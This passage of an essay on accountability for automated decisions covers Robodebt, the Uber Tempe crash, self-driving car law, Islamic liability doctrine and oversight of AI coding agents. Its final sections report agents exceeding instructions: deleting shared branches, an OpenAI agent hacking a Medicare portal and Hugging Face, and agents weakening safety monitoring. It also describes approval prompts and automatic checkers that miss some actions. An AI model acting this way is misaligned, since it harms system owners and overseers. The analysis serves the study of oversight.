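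The lack of consequences may explain the later years better. The department could ignore the tribunal without penalty, and ending the scheme would have meant giving up the savings. However, fear of blame can also prolong a bad scheme. Human Services hired the consultants PwC to review the online system in 2017 but never received their final report. The Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a senior official who feared criticism for her part in the system's problems had probably told PwC not to deliver it. Harsher penalties for mistakes might have made such officials hide more, whereas penalties for concealment and publication of the tribunal's rulings would have made mistakes harder to hide.

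The evidence therefore suggests that the main cause was a failure of authorization, and it is strongest for the decision in March 2015. Reviewing each case would have reduced the harm a good deal, but only if reviewers had still been required to seek evidence.

### Who paid and who answered

In 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised that it could not defend a central claim in a class action, the government promised to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of about A$1,960 each, and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised for the scheme in June 2020, according to APRA (2024). The government settled the class action that November for A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after evidence from the royal commission led victims to reopen the case. In September 2026 parliament passed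 a law to facilitate the later payments, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

Refunds could not undo all of the harm. Canberra Daily reports that people have linked the scheme to a number of suicides. Taxpayers, including the victims, also paid for the settlements. In a report that Ibn Qudamah cites, the caliph Umar summoned a woman who was so frightened that she gave birth on the way, and the baby died. Some of Umar's companions told him that he owed nothing. Ali replied that if they had said this to please Umar, they had not been honest with him, and that Umar owed blood money because he had frightened her. Umar had his own tribe pay it.

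Few individuals answered for Robodebt in any comparable way. Holmes referred six people to the Anti-Corruption Commission. Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that the commission at first declined to investigate, partly because it could not impose any sanction. It reconsidered after its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest.

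In March 2026 the Commission found that Withnell and Serena Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Both had retired. The Commission did not refer them to prosecutors because key admissions they had made to its investigators could not be used in a criminal court. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. The government had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. She called the decision not to seek charges "grossly disappointing" in a report by Michael West Media, *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

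In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached the code of conduct, including two department heads who had already left. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law to allow disciplinary declarations against former officials.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the *problem of many hands* in 1980. When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to find anyone responsible for all of it. In Robodebt, each person could also say they had relied on someone else. Ministers relied on department heads, who relied on their staff. The Ombudsman relied on Social Services, and ministers then relied on the Ombudsman.

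Al-Bukhari records that when several people killed a boy, Umar said he would have executed everyone in San'a if they had all taken part. Under this ruling, sharing in an act did not reduce anyone's responsibility. But those killers all knew what they were doing, so the ruling would apply more easily to Withnell and Wilson than to a minister who relied on the paperwork.

Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the class action settlement in 2021, thought that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. In war, commanders can be held responsible for crimes they should have known about, but Australia's anti-corruption law sets a different test. Quiggin (2026) argues in *The case for abolishing the NACC* that the law, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission interprets it, can hardly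 be applied to politicians and senior public servants.

An office that wanted someone to answer for its AI system would have to assign that responsibility in advance. It could name one person who must obtain legal advice, receive every adverse ruling and stop the system if either shows that it is unlawful. That person could not later claim that the warnings had gone to someone else.

### What Australia has changed

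The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle, and has made the most progress on the approval stage. By February 2026 it had put in place the recommended rules for cabinet proposals. Departments must state whether a scheme needs a change in the law, attach any legal advice on that question, and record whether the government's own solicitors agree with that advice. A minister in Morrison's position should now see the advice itself.

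Officials also have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman. According to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*, withholding reasonable assistance would become an offence. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for departments preparing new laws, now requires express legislative authority for any system that makes administrative decisions under legislation.

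The government has been much slower to regulate automated decision-making. Holmes recommended that it consider a common legal framework that would give people a clear way to seek review, require plain explanations, and open the rules and algorithms to independent experts. She also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. A public consultation on the framework ended in January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), and the department was still working on the framework in September 2026.

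That month Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions and keep humans accountable, and would generally stop them from automating discretionary judgments. Chaney (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support it. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney considers that the reforms so far protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

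*Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported in August that Parliament had passed a contested bill on the national disability insurance scheme. FeedBagel's *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns* quotes a clause from the proposal that allows automation even where a decision involves discretion, an evaluative judgment or "a state of mind being formed". A program has no state of mind, so the law would have to treat it as if it had one. In one of the 2019 cases, the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. A debt would be harder to challenge on that ground if the law let a program count as satisfied.

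## Self-driving cars and the company that answers for them

Companies that test self-driving cars usually start by paying a person to sit in the car and watch everything it does, the opposite of Robodebt's arrangement. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with its own driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was on the loop. Some companies have since removed the person from the car, and Britain has passed a law under which a company answers for how the car drives.

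### Six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
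| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as unknown again, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, registered an emergency and held off braking for one second |
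| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Its sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed its classification, so it could not track her steady walk across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although it trained its safety drivers to expect them.

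Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

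Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down, the last time for five seconds, and looked up one second before impact. Her lawyers later said that the phone playing the show was on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on another phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

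So the human check could have worked that night, but Uber had much less reason to expect it to work every night. Vasquez had driven the same loop 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people who monitor a machine gradually stop monitoring it well. Uber originally put two people in each car. In autumn 2017 it cut this to one, on the grounds that a new tablet had made the second person's note-taking easy enough for the driver. The cut also let Uber run more cars.

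Uber also had cameras pointing at its drivers, but managers seldom looked at the video. From the video they did watch between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's video before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. By al-Mawardi's standard, Uber had appointed an overseer but failed to inspect the overseer's work.

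### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign legal blame.

Prosecutors treated the driver and the company very differently. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and Jones Day (2019), a law firm, notes that the office gave no reasons. Meyer (2019) reports that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three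 years' supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had had one job, to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) includes Tempe among its examples. A moral crumple zone protects a technology's reputation by putting the blame on the nearest operator, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had tolerated a faulty pipe for weeks.

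Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public heard about the overdoses only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, so the press blamed the computer and not the technicians. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a well-publicised accident, before anybody has investigated. Soon after the Tempe crash, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver could face charges.

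Vasquez fits the idea of a moral crumple zone less well than the plant operators do. Their instruments misled them, whereas she could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen. She did something wrong, and it would be odd to excuse her because the company did too. But Elish is surely right that Uber gave her a job that people do badly. Uber's managers chose the software, the single driver and the infrequent checks, and none of them has been convicted. So someone can be a moral crumple zone even if they deserve part of the blame.

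### Britain's authorised companies

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* addresses this problem by counting a vehicle as travelling "autonomously" only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately. Uber's test car would not have qualified. Before authorising a vehicle, the transport secretary must be satisfied that it can safely and legally travel autonomously in specified places and conditions.

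Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which will probably be the manufacturer or the software developer. This company has general responsibility for ensuring the car continues to meet the test. It must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the work. A public register will record its name, so the family of someone like Herzberg could look up who answers for the car.

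Some cars will still need a person who can take over, whom the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the *user-in-charge*. Under Part 2 of the Act, this person commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, even if it runs a red light while they are reading a newspaper. The immunity does not cover being drunk or unlicensed, leaving tolls unpaid, walking away from a badly parked car, or tampering with the system so that it works where it should not.

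The most important exception is the *transition demand*, in which the car tells the user-in-charge to take control within a set period. The person loses the immunity when that period ends. But the transport secretary must set rules designed to give the person enough time to get ready, whereas Vasquez got an alert a fifth of a second before the impact. The rules must also aim to ensure that the car drives safely in the meantime and copes if nobody responds. If the car fails to cope, the person keeps the immunity.

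When a car has no user-in-charge, a *licensed operator* must oversee the journey. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems, but the Act does not require anyone to watch each car continuously.

Authorised cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2026 the government proposed setting the standard at exactly that level. The Department for Transport's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), argues that this is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought the standard too low. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher one and that trying to impose one would delay the safety benefits.

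The Act's heaviest penalties are for concealing information. A company that gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to supply required information, commits a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if a dangerous incident later kills or seriously injures someone and accurate information would have revealed a higher risk of that kind of incident.

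A company cannot go to prison, so the government may require it to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information. If the company commits the offence, so does the nominee, unless the nominee can prove that they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers who consented to the offence or connived in it are guilty too. The nominee resembles the general in Champagne and Tonkens' proposal, who accepts blame in advance for whatever a weapon does. But a British nominee must agree to the role and can escape conviction if they did the job properly. This answers much of the objection that nobody becomes guilty just by volunteering.

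An American case shows why this offence matters. In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to federal regulators, and in 2024 it admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. A regulator who did not know about the dragging could not have made an informed decision about whether to leave Cruise's other cars on the road. The authorization view has the same problem if the people who authorize a system depend on its supplier for the facts.

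However, the nominee answers only for information. If a company reports everything truthfully and its car still kills a pedestrian through bad driving, the sanctions are mainly regulatory. The transport secretary can restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, even over a single traffic offence by the car. The government can also issue fines and orders to put things right. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victims. The company would therefore lose money and possibly its business, but no particular person would necessarily have to explain the death to the family.

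None of this applies to cars on British roads yet. The transport secretary cannot authorise a vehicle until both houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The draft contains ten principles (Bourne, 2026), and consultation on it closed on 9 September. Full implementation, including authorisation, is expected in the second half of 2027 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The first parts of the Act to take effect already provide a legal basis for self-driving taxi and bus services, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

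### Waymo's cars and their remote staff

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, it said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars. With about 43 cars per assistant, they cannot watch every car continuously. They help when a car sends a request, for instance by confirming whether a road is closed. Waymo says they do not steer and the car can reject their advice.

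Asking a human does not always make the car safer. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and asked a human assistant whether the bus's warning signals were on. The assistant wrongly said no, so the car drove past the bus while children could have been crossing, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings.

The evidence on injuries favours the cars. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026). An earlier study of insurance claims, which the Department for Transport cites, found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles.

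Waymo made the main comparison itself, and the insurance study also relied on its data. Companies have to report crashes to federal regulators, so Waymo would find it hard to hide many, but choosing a fair group of human drivers for comparison involves judgment. The figures are also weak evidence about deaths. Crashes in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles of ordinary driving would produce about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison. Being much safer than typical drivers also doesn't establish that the cars meet British law's standard of a careful and competent driver.

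Even with these reservations, Waymo's record is the best evidence so far that a system can be safe without a human approving each action. Human drivers decide every turn and stop themselves, yet they seem to injure people several times as often. A defender of the per-decision view can reply that a left turn doesn't judge anyone. Passengers need to arrive unhurt but aren't owed reasons for each lane change, whereas the zakat office owes the widow reasons. Crashes are also easier to count than wrongful refusals, so Waymo can find and correct its mistakes more easily than the office can.

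On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a closed construction zone, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. These incidents would not appear in Waymo's count of injury crashes, but they would matter under Britain's draft principles, which assess whether a car obeys traffic rules and anticipates hazards.

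The incidents also show a risk of replacing many drivers with one program. When a human driver misreads a closure, the next driver may not, but several Waymo cars made the same mistake. As in Robodebt, one error could spread through every case the system handled. But California took all the cars off its freeways with one order, which it could not do with careless human drivers.

Until recently, California police could do little about a single traffic offence by a self-driving car. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, a law called AB 1777 has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no fine, so its effect depends on whether the department responds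 to a pattern of notices by restricting or suspending the company's permit.

Recalls also apply to the whole fleet. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two on the same day, one for a problem it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. When a company issues a recall without a fix, it admits a fault, but the company or its regulator still has to decide whether the cars may run in the meantime.

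### The whale and the driverless car

Islamic jurists have started to discuss who is answerable when a self-driving car kills someone. In *Liability for Errors Resulting from Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Jordan's state fatwa body, the Iftaa' Department, Farhan (2025) takes the example of a company that programs a self-driving car, which then causes a fatal accident. The machine is the direct agent but cannot be liable, and the company is at most an indirect cause.

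Farhan, a mufti, compares two classical cases. In the first, one man throws another from a height and a third man cuts the victim in two with a sword as he falls. The swordsman is liable. In the second, a man throws someone into deep water and a whale swallows the victim. The thrower is liable, because a whale has no legal capacity. Farhan thinks a machine is like the whale, so liability passes back to a human.

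The comparison works best when the car is empty. By analogy with the whale case, Uber would be answerable for Herzberg's death in Tempe. By analogy with the sword case, Vasquez might be answerable instead, since she was a capable adult who came between the company's act and the death. But Vasquez failed to prevent a blow rather than striking one, as the swordsman did. The whale case is also an imperfect match, because the thrower put his victim in the water on purpose, while Uber's engineers never chose Herzberg as a victim. There were also many engineers, so even if the machine is like the whale, it is unclear which of them corresponds to the thrower.

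Farhan also compares AI to an animal, as some of the scholars at Doha did. The maxim he cites makes both the animal's rider and the person leading it liable. A passenger in a Waymo car sits where a rider would but controls nothing. The company that sends the car out is more like the person leading the animal. Jurists sometimes made owners pay even when nobody was leading the animal. In a well-known ruling, the Prophet told farmers to guard their crops by day and held livestock owners responsible for damage at night, when they were supposed to keep their animals in. *The Liability of Non-Human Acts (Al-‘Ajma’ Jubar)* (2024) discusses this distinction and when jurists may compare cars to animals. It offers a fairly good basis for making a company pay for damage caused by a car it released without enough care.

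Farhan is confident that the operator or the programmer must pay compensation, because Jordan's Civil Code makes anyone who causes harm pay for it, even a person who lacks discernment, and he considers the machine a mere tool. Earlier in the article, however, he says such a machine is more than a tool because it makes certain decisions. He also does not explain how to choose between the operator and the programmer. *Civil Liability for Damages Caused by Autonomous Decisions of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a study of Saudi, French and European law, would avoid the choice by making the parties jointly liable, with compulsory insurance for high-risk systems backed by a compensation fund. That would get money to a victim's family quickly, but it would not identify anyone who had done wrong.

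Farhan leaves punishment unresolved. He reports another scholar's view that a person who kills with a machine they control may face retaliation, as if the machine were a knife, but he thinks most cases need new legislation. He also asks who owes the blood money and expiation for deaths involving self-driving systems, but does not answer.

Expiation is harder to assign to a company than blood money. The Qur'an (4:92) requires a person who kills a believer by mistake to pay blood money to the family and to free a slave or, failing that, to fast for two consecutive months. A company or its insurer can pay the blood money but cannot fast. The Hanafis do not require expiation from someone who caused a death only indirectly, so on their view the engineers might owe none. The Shafi'is require it even from a man who wrongfully digs a well if someone dies by falling into it. If they are right, at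 least one person at the company may have to fast, and listing the company on a public register does not identify that person.

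## AI agents whose users approve their actions

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser and a command line, that takes one action after another until it has finished a task. It can take on almost any job that a person does at a computer. Many agents ask the user's permission before some actions. This puts a human in the loop dozens of times an hour, which seems to be what supporters of the per-decision view want.

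### Sixty steps to fix a form

Suppose the ministry has redesigned the zakat application form, and the office's system now misreads the box for debts. A programmer at the office asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix the fault. The model reads the request and chooses an action, such as opening a file. A program on the programmer's computer carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next one. A permission prompt interrupts this cycle before the program carries out the chosen action. The prompt shows the command, and the program waits until the programmer accepts or refuses it.

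In March 2026 Claude Code still asked by default for approval of every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It could read files without asking. If the repair takes sixty actions, they might divide up like this:

| Stage | Actions | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code and searching for the fault | 24 | 0 |
| Editing files | 12 | 12 |
| Running tests and small scripts | 20 | 20 |
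| Installing software and changing the live database | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 60 | 36 |

A programmer who glances at each of 36 approval prompts for five seconds spends three minutes on them. Thinking about each one for two minutes takes 72 minutes, and the programmer might have fixed the fault without an agent in that time.

Some approval prompts are also hard to judge on their own. A command to run a script may be only a few words long, but whether it is safe depends on what the agent wrote in the script ten steps earlier. The command that changes the live database could alter the recorded debts of every family the office supports, but its prompt looks much like the other 35.

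### How often users say yes

Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the share was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At that rate the programmer would refuse about one of the 36 prompts. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands in a coding task are harmless and a careful programmer would accept them too.

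Anthropic tested attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, although accepting it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. A separate AI model checked the same commands and blocked 937 (89 per cent).

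The testers caught only six commands that the model missed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since they were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells an agent that people can leave running for hours. But the testers caught so few dangerous commands that real users could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

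Anthropic's evidence from real use points the same way. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. This evidence is harder to interpret because people may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would explain some of the gap.

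Prompts also take time. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is for a dangerous command. At a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, users would answer about 7,350 prompts for every dangerous command they stopped, or about 20 hours of work at ten seconds each. That might be worthwhile if the command would have wiped an office's records, but users could do much more good by spending those hours checking the few commands that can cause such damage.

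People are more discriminating when Claude shows them a plan for the whole task before starting, and they reject 39 per cent of these plans. A rejection may mean only that the user wants a different feature, but it suggests that the user read the plan. The zakat office's programmer is more likely to notice a change to the live database in a six-step plan than at the thirty-third approval prompt.

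### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all approval prompts, and that 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands.

In February 2026 the company published a study of how this habit develops. Among new users, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, as Blockchain News reports, compared with more than 40 per cent among people who had reached 750 sessions. Yet the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work that Claude does between one message from the user and the next.)

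These figures come from everyday use, not an experiment. The approval rates cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, according to the captions in MarketNews' copy of the study (2026). Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was running about five a day, and may have been keener on automation from the start than people who stopped after ten. Claude Code also required manual approval unless users changed the setting. Part of the rise may therefore come from users adjusting the product to suit themselves, according to the study's text as reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

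Experienced users may have become bored and stopped paying attention, or they may have made a sensible move from being in the loop to being on the loop. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes being on the loop as the usual arrangement among software engineers, who hand over a limited task, stay near enough to interrupt, and check evidence such as test results.

The increase in interruptions weakly supports the second explanation. Users who approve each action have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse at the prompt. Automatic approval would therefore lead to more interruptions even if users paid no more attention than before. Users may also interrupt for reasons unrelated to danger, such as remembering a detail or losing patience.

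The experiment is good evidence that the testers paid too little attention to individual prompts, but it doesn't show that they would supervise badly. A programmer who finds a bad edit the next morning can usually undo it, whereas a Patriot crew had seconds to stop a missile. So supervision is a reasonable choice for the twelve edits in the zakat office's repair, but a much worse one for the change to the live database. Advice from Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), also includes live monitoring of agents, logs of their actions and a way to halt them.

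On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check, which it calls auto mode, the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, an AI model reviews the riskier actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but in auto mode the programmer has to remember to do so.

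Anthropic in effect decided for many users how closely they would watch their agents. Users who had never chosen a setting got a notice, and their new sessions then started in auto mode. They could easily switch back, but an on-screen notice is weak evidence that someone knowingly authorized a system, particularly in a product whose users accept 97 per cent of the prompts they see.

### What an instruction permits

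The automatic check also makes mistakes, often about whether the user consented. Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check let through about nine of them (17 per cent). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

Anthropic's log of incidents contains several vague instructions of this kind. One user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and it started deleting branches on a shared server when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. When another user said "cancel my job", Claude found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Al-Mawardi, who required clear words to appoint a minister, would have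 thought both instructions too loose. In October OpenAI reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, which raises the same question of what a user has authorized.

On a strict view, users authorize only what they name. Anthropic roughly followed this principle when it instructed its checking model to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Nobody could apply the principle to every action, because people use agents to avoid naming each step. It is more practical for actions that destroy something or affect other people, and auto mode mostly reserves its check for riskier actions.

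The user may still be answerable when an agent exceeds its instructions. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a server has not authorized it to delete a colleague's work, but has given it the access to do so. A human agent who disobeyed instructions would have to pay for the loss. An AI agent cannot pay, so the user, the maker or the colleague bears the loss.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 while no user was watching. The agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of public ones, had been given the task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the incident using documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it hacked into a portal for statistics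 on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. It also read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI authorized the agent's work, since it was running the agent as part of its own training and evaluation, but nobody authorized the break-in. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its models accessed government sites in ways "they were not authorised to".

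A person could not have approved each run. In a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs, OpenAI found that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, an American technology company. Approving one billion runs at one second each would take about 32 years. In practice, the company could choose which websites its agents could reach and how soon someone would examine what they had done there. The duty al-Mawardi described, to inspect a minister's work, applies naturally to the second choice. OpenAI inspected its agents' work only after the breach.

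OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August. The company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, noticed the message about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. The email came 83 days after the breach, which OpenAI had known about for at least 29 days.

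OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts before telling those affected, but accepted that it should have told them much sooner. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. People cannot demand an account of something they don't know has happened, so the delay was itself a failure of answerability.

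Kwon promised to notify affected parties immediately in future, to review tests as far back as November 2025 and to monitor the training of new models more closely. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Kwon was senior enough to speak for the company, but in his apology he did not identify who had decided to let an agent without the usual safeguards reach government websites.

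The company also offered to help Australia develop ways of disclosing such incidents, and described this as one way of taking accountability. This work is useful, but accountability normally includes facing consequences. The government wanted to bring criminal charges if it could. In late September it had still not determined who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter raised the subject again on 10 November. He called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

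The government then accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a regulator that can penalise companies that do not rapidly report incidents. One recommendation is that agencies consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

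This offence would apply if the model caused harm and the company had not taken enough care. Unlike command responsibility, it would not depend on a crime by the machine. As the review describes it, the offence applies to the company, whereas Britain's law on self-driving cars can also apply to a nominated individual.

### Who answers under current rules

Under a California law called AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Mufti Khalid Saifullah reasoned similarly about slaughtering machines, but he held the nearest human responsible. AB 316 leaves the court to decide which defendant, if any, is liable.

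Defendants may still deny that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and argue that someone else was at fault. If a coding agent wiped a client's database, its maker could blame the programmer who had clicked "approve". The approval prompt would then have made the programmer a moral crumple zone. Anthropic's experiment would be useful evidence for the defence, because about six in seven testers accepted a clearly dangerous command.

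Singapore has concentrated on what organisations should do beforehand. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The authority advises organisations to limit which tools and data an agent can use, and to require a person's approval at checkpoints, such as before irreversible steps like making a payment or permanently deleting data, or when the agent behaves unusually. It also advises them to divide responsibilities among the leaders who set an agent's purpose, the teams that build and secure it, and the people who use it.

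In the zakat office, this approach might reduce the 36 prompts to the four for installing software and changing the live database. Reviewing these at five minutes each would take a manageable 20 minutes, but the programmer might still approve dangerous commands. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 17 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. A better prompt might show that the command would change the recorded debts of 4,000 families, so that the programmer didn't have to work this out from a line of code.

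The division of responsibilities is closer to the authorization view. But if an agent deletes the wrong records, the leader may blame the builders, who may blame the user. As with Robodebt, the organisation would also need one named person to answer for the whole arrangement.

Gulf governments also want AI to deliver public services. Abu Dhabi aims to have an "AI-native" government by 2027, and in 2025 it announced a feature in its public services app, TAMM, that handles routine tasks for residents, such as renewing licences and paying bills. A resident who turns this feature on appoints an agent for a small, specific job, and can usually recover the money if it pays the wrong bill. It is less clear who is answerable if a government's own agent refuses someone a benefit. The UAE charter includes a principle of human oversight, but that principle does not name an official who would be answerable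 for the refusal.

### Teams of agents

Agents can hand parts of a task to other agents, which makes it harder to trace what the user authorized. The second agent receives the first agent's message as if it came from the user, so everything in it appears to have the user's permission. Anthropic's automatic check therefore examines a task when one agent hands it to another. Muslim jurists had the same worry about a *wakil* (agent) who delegates work without asking the principal.

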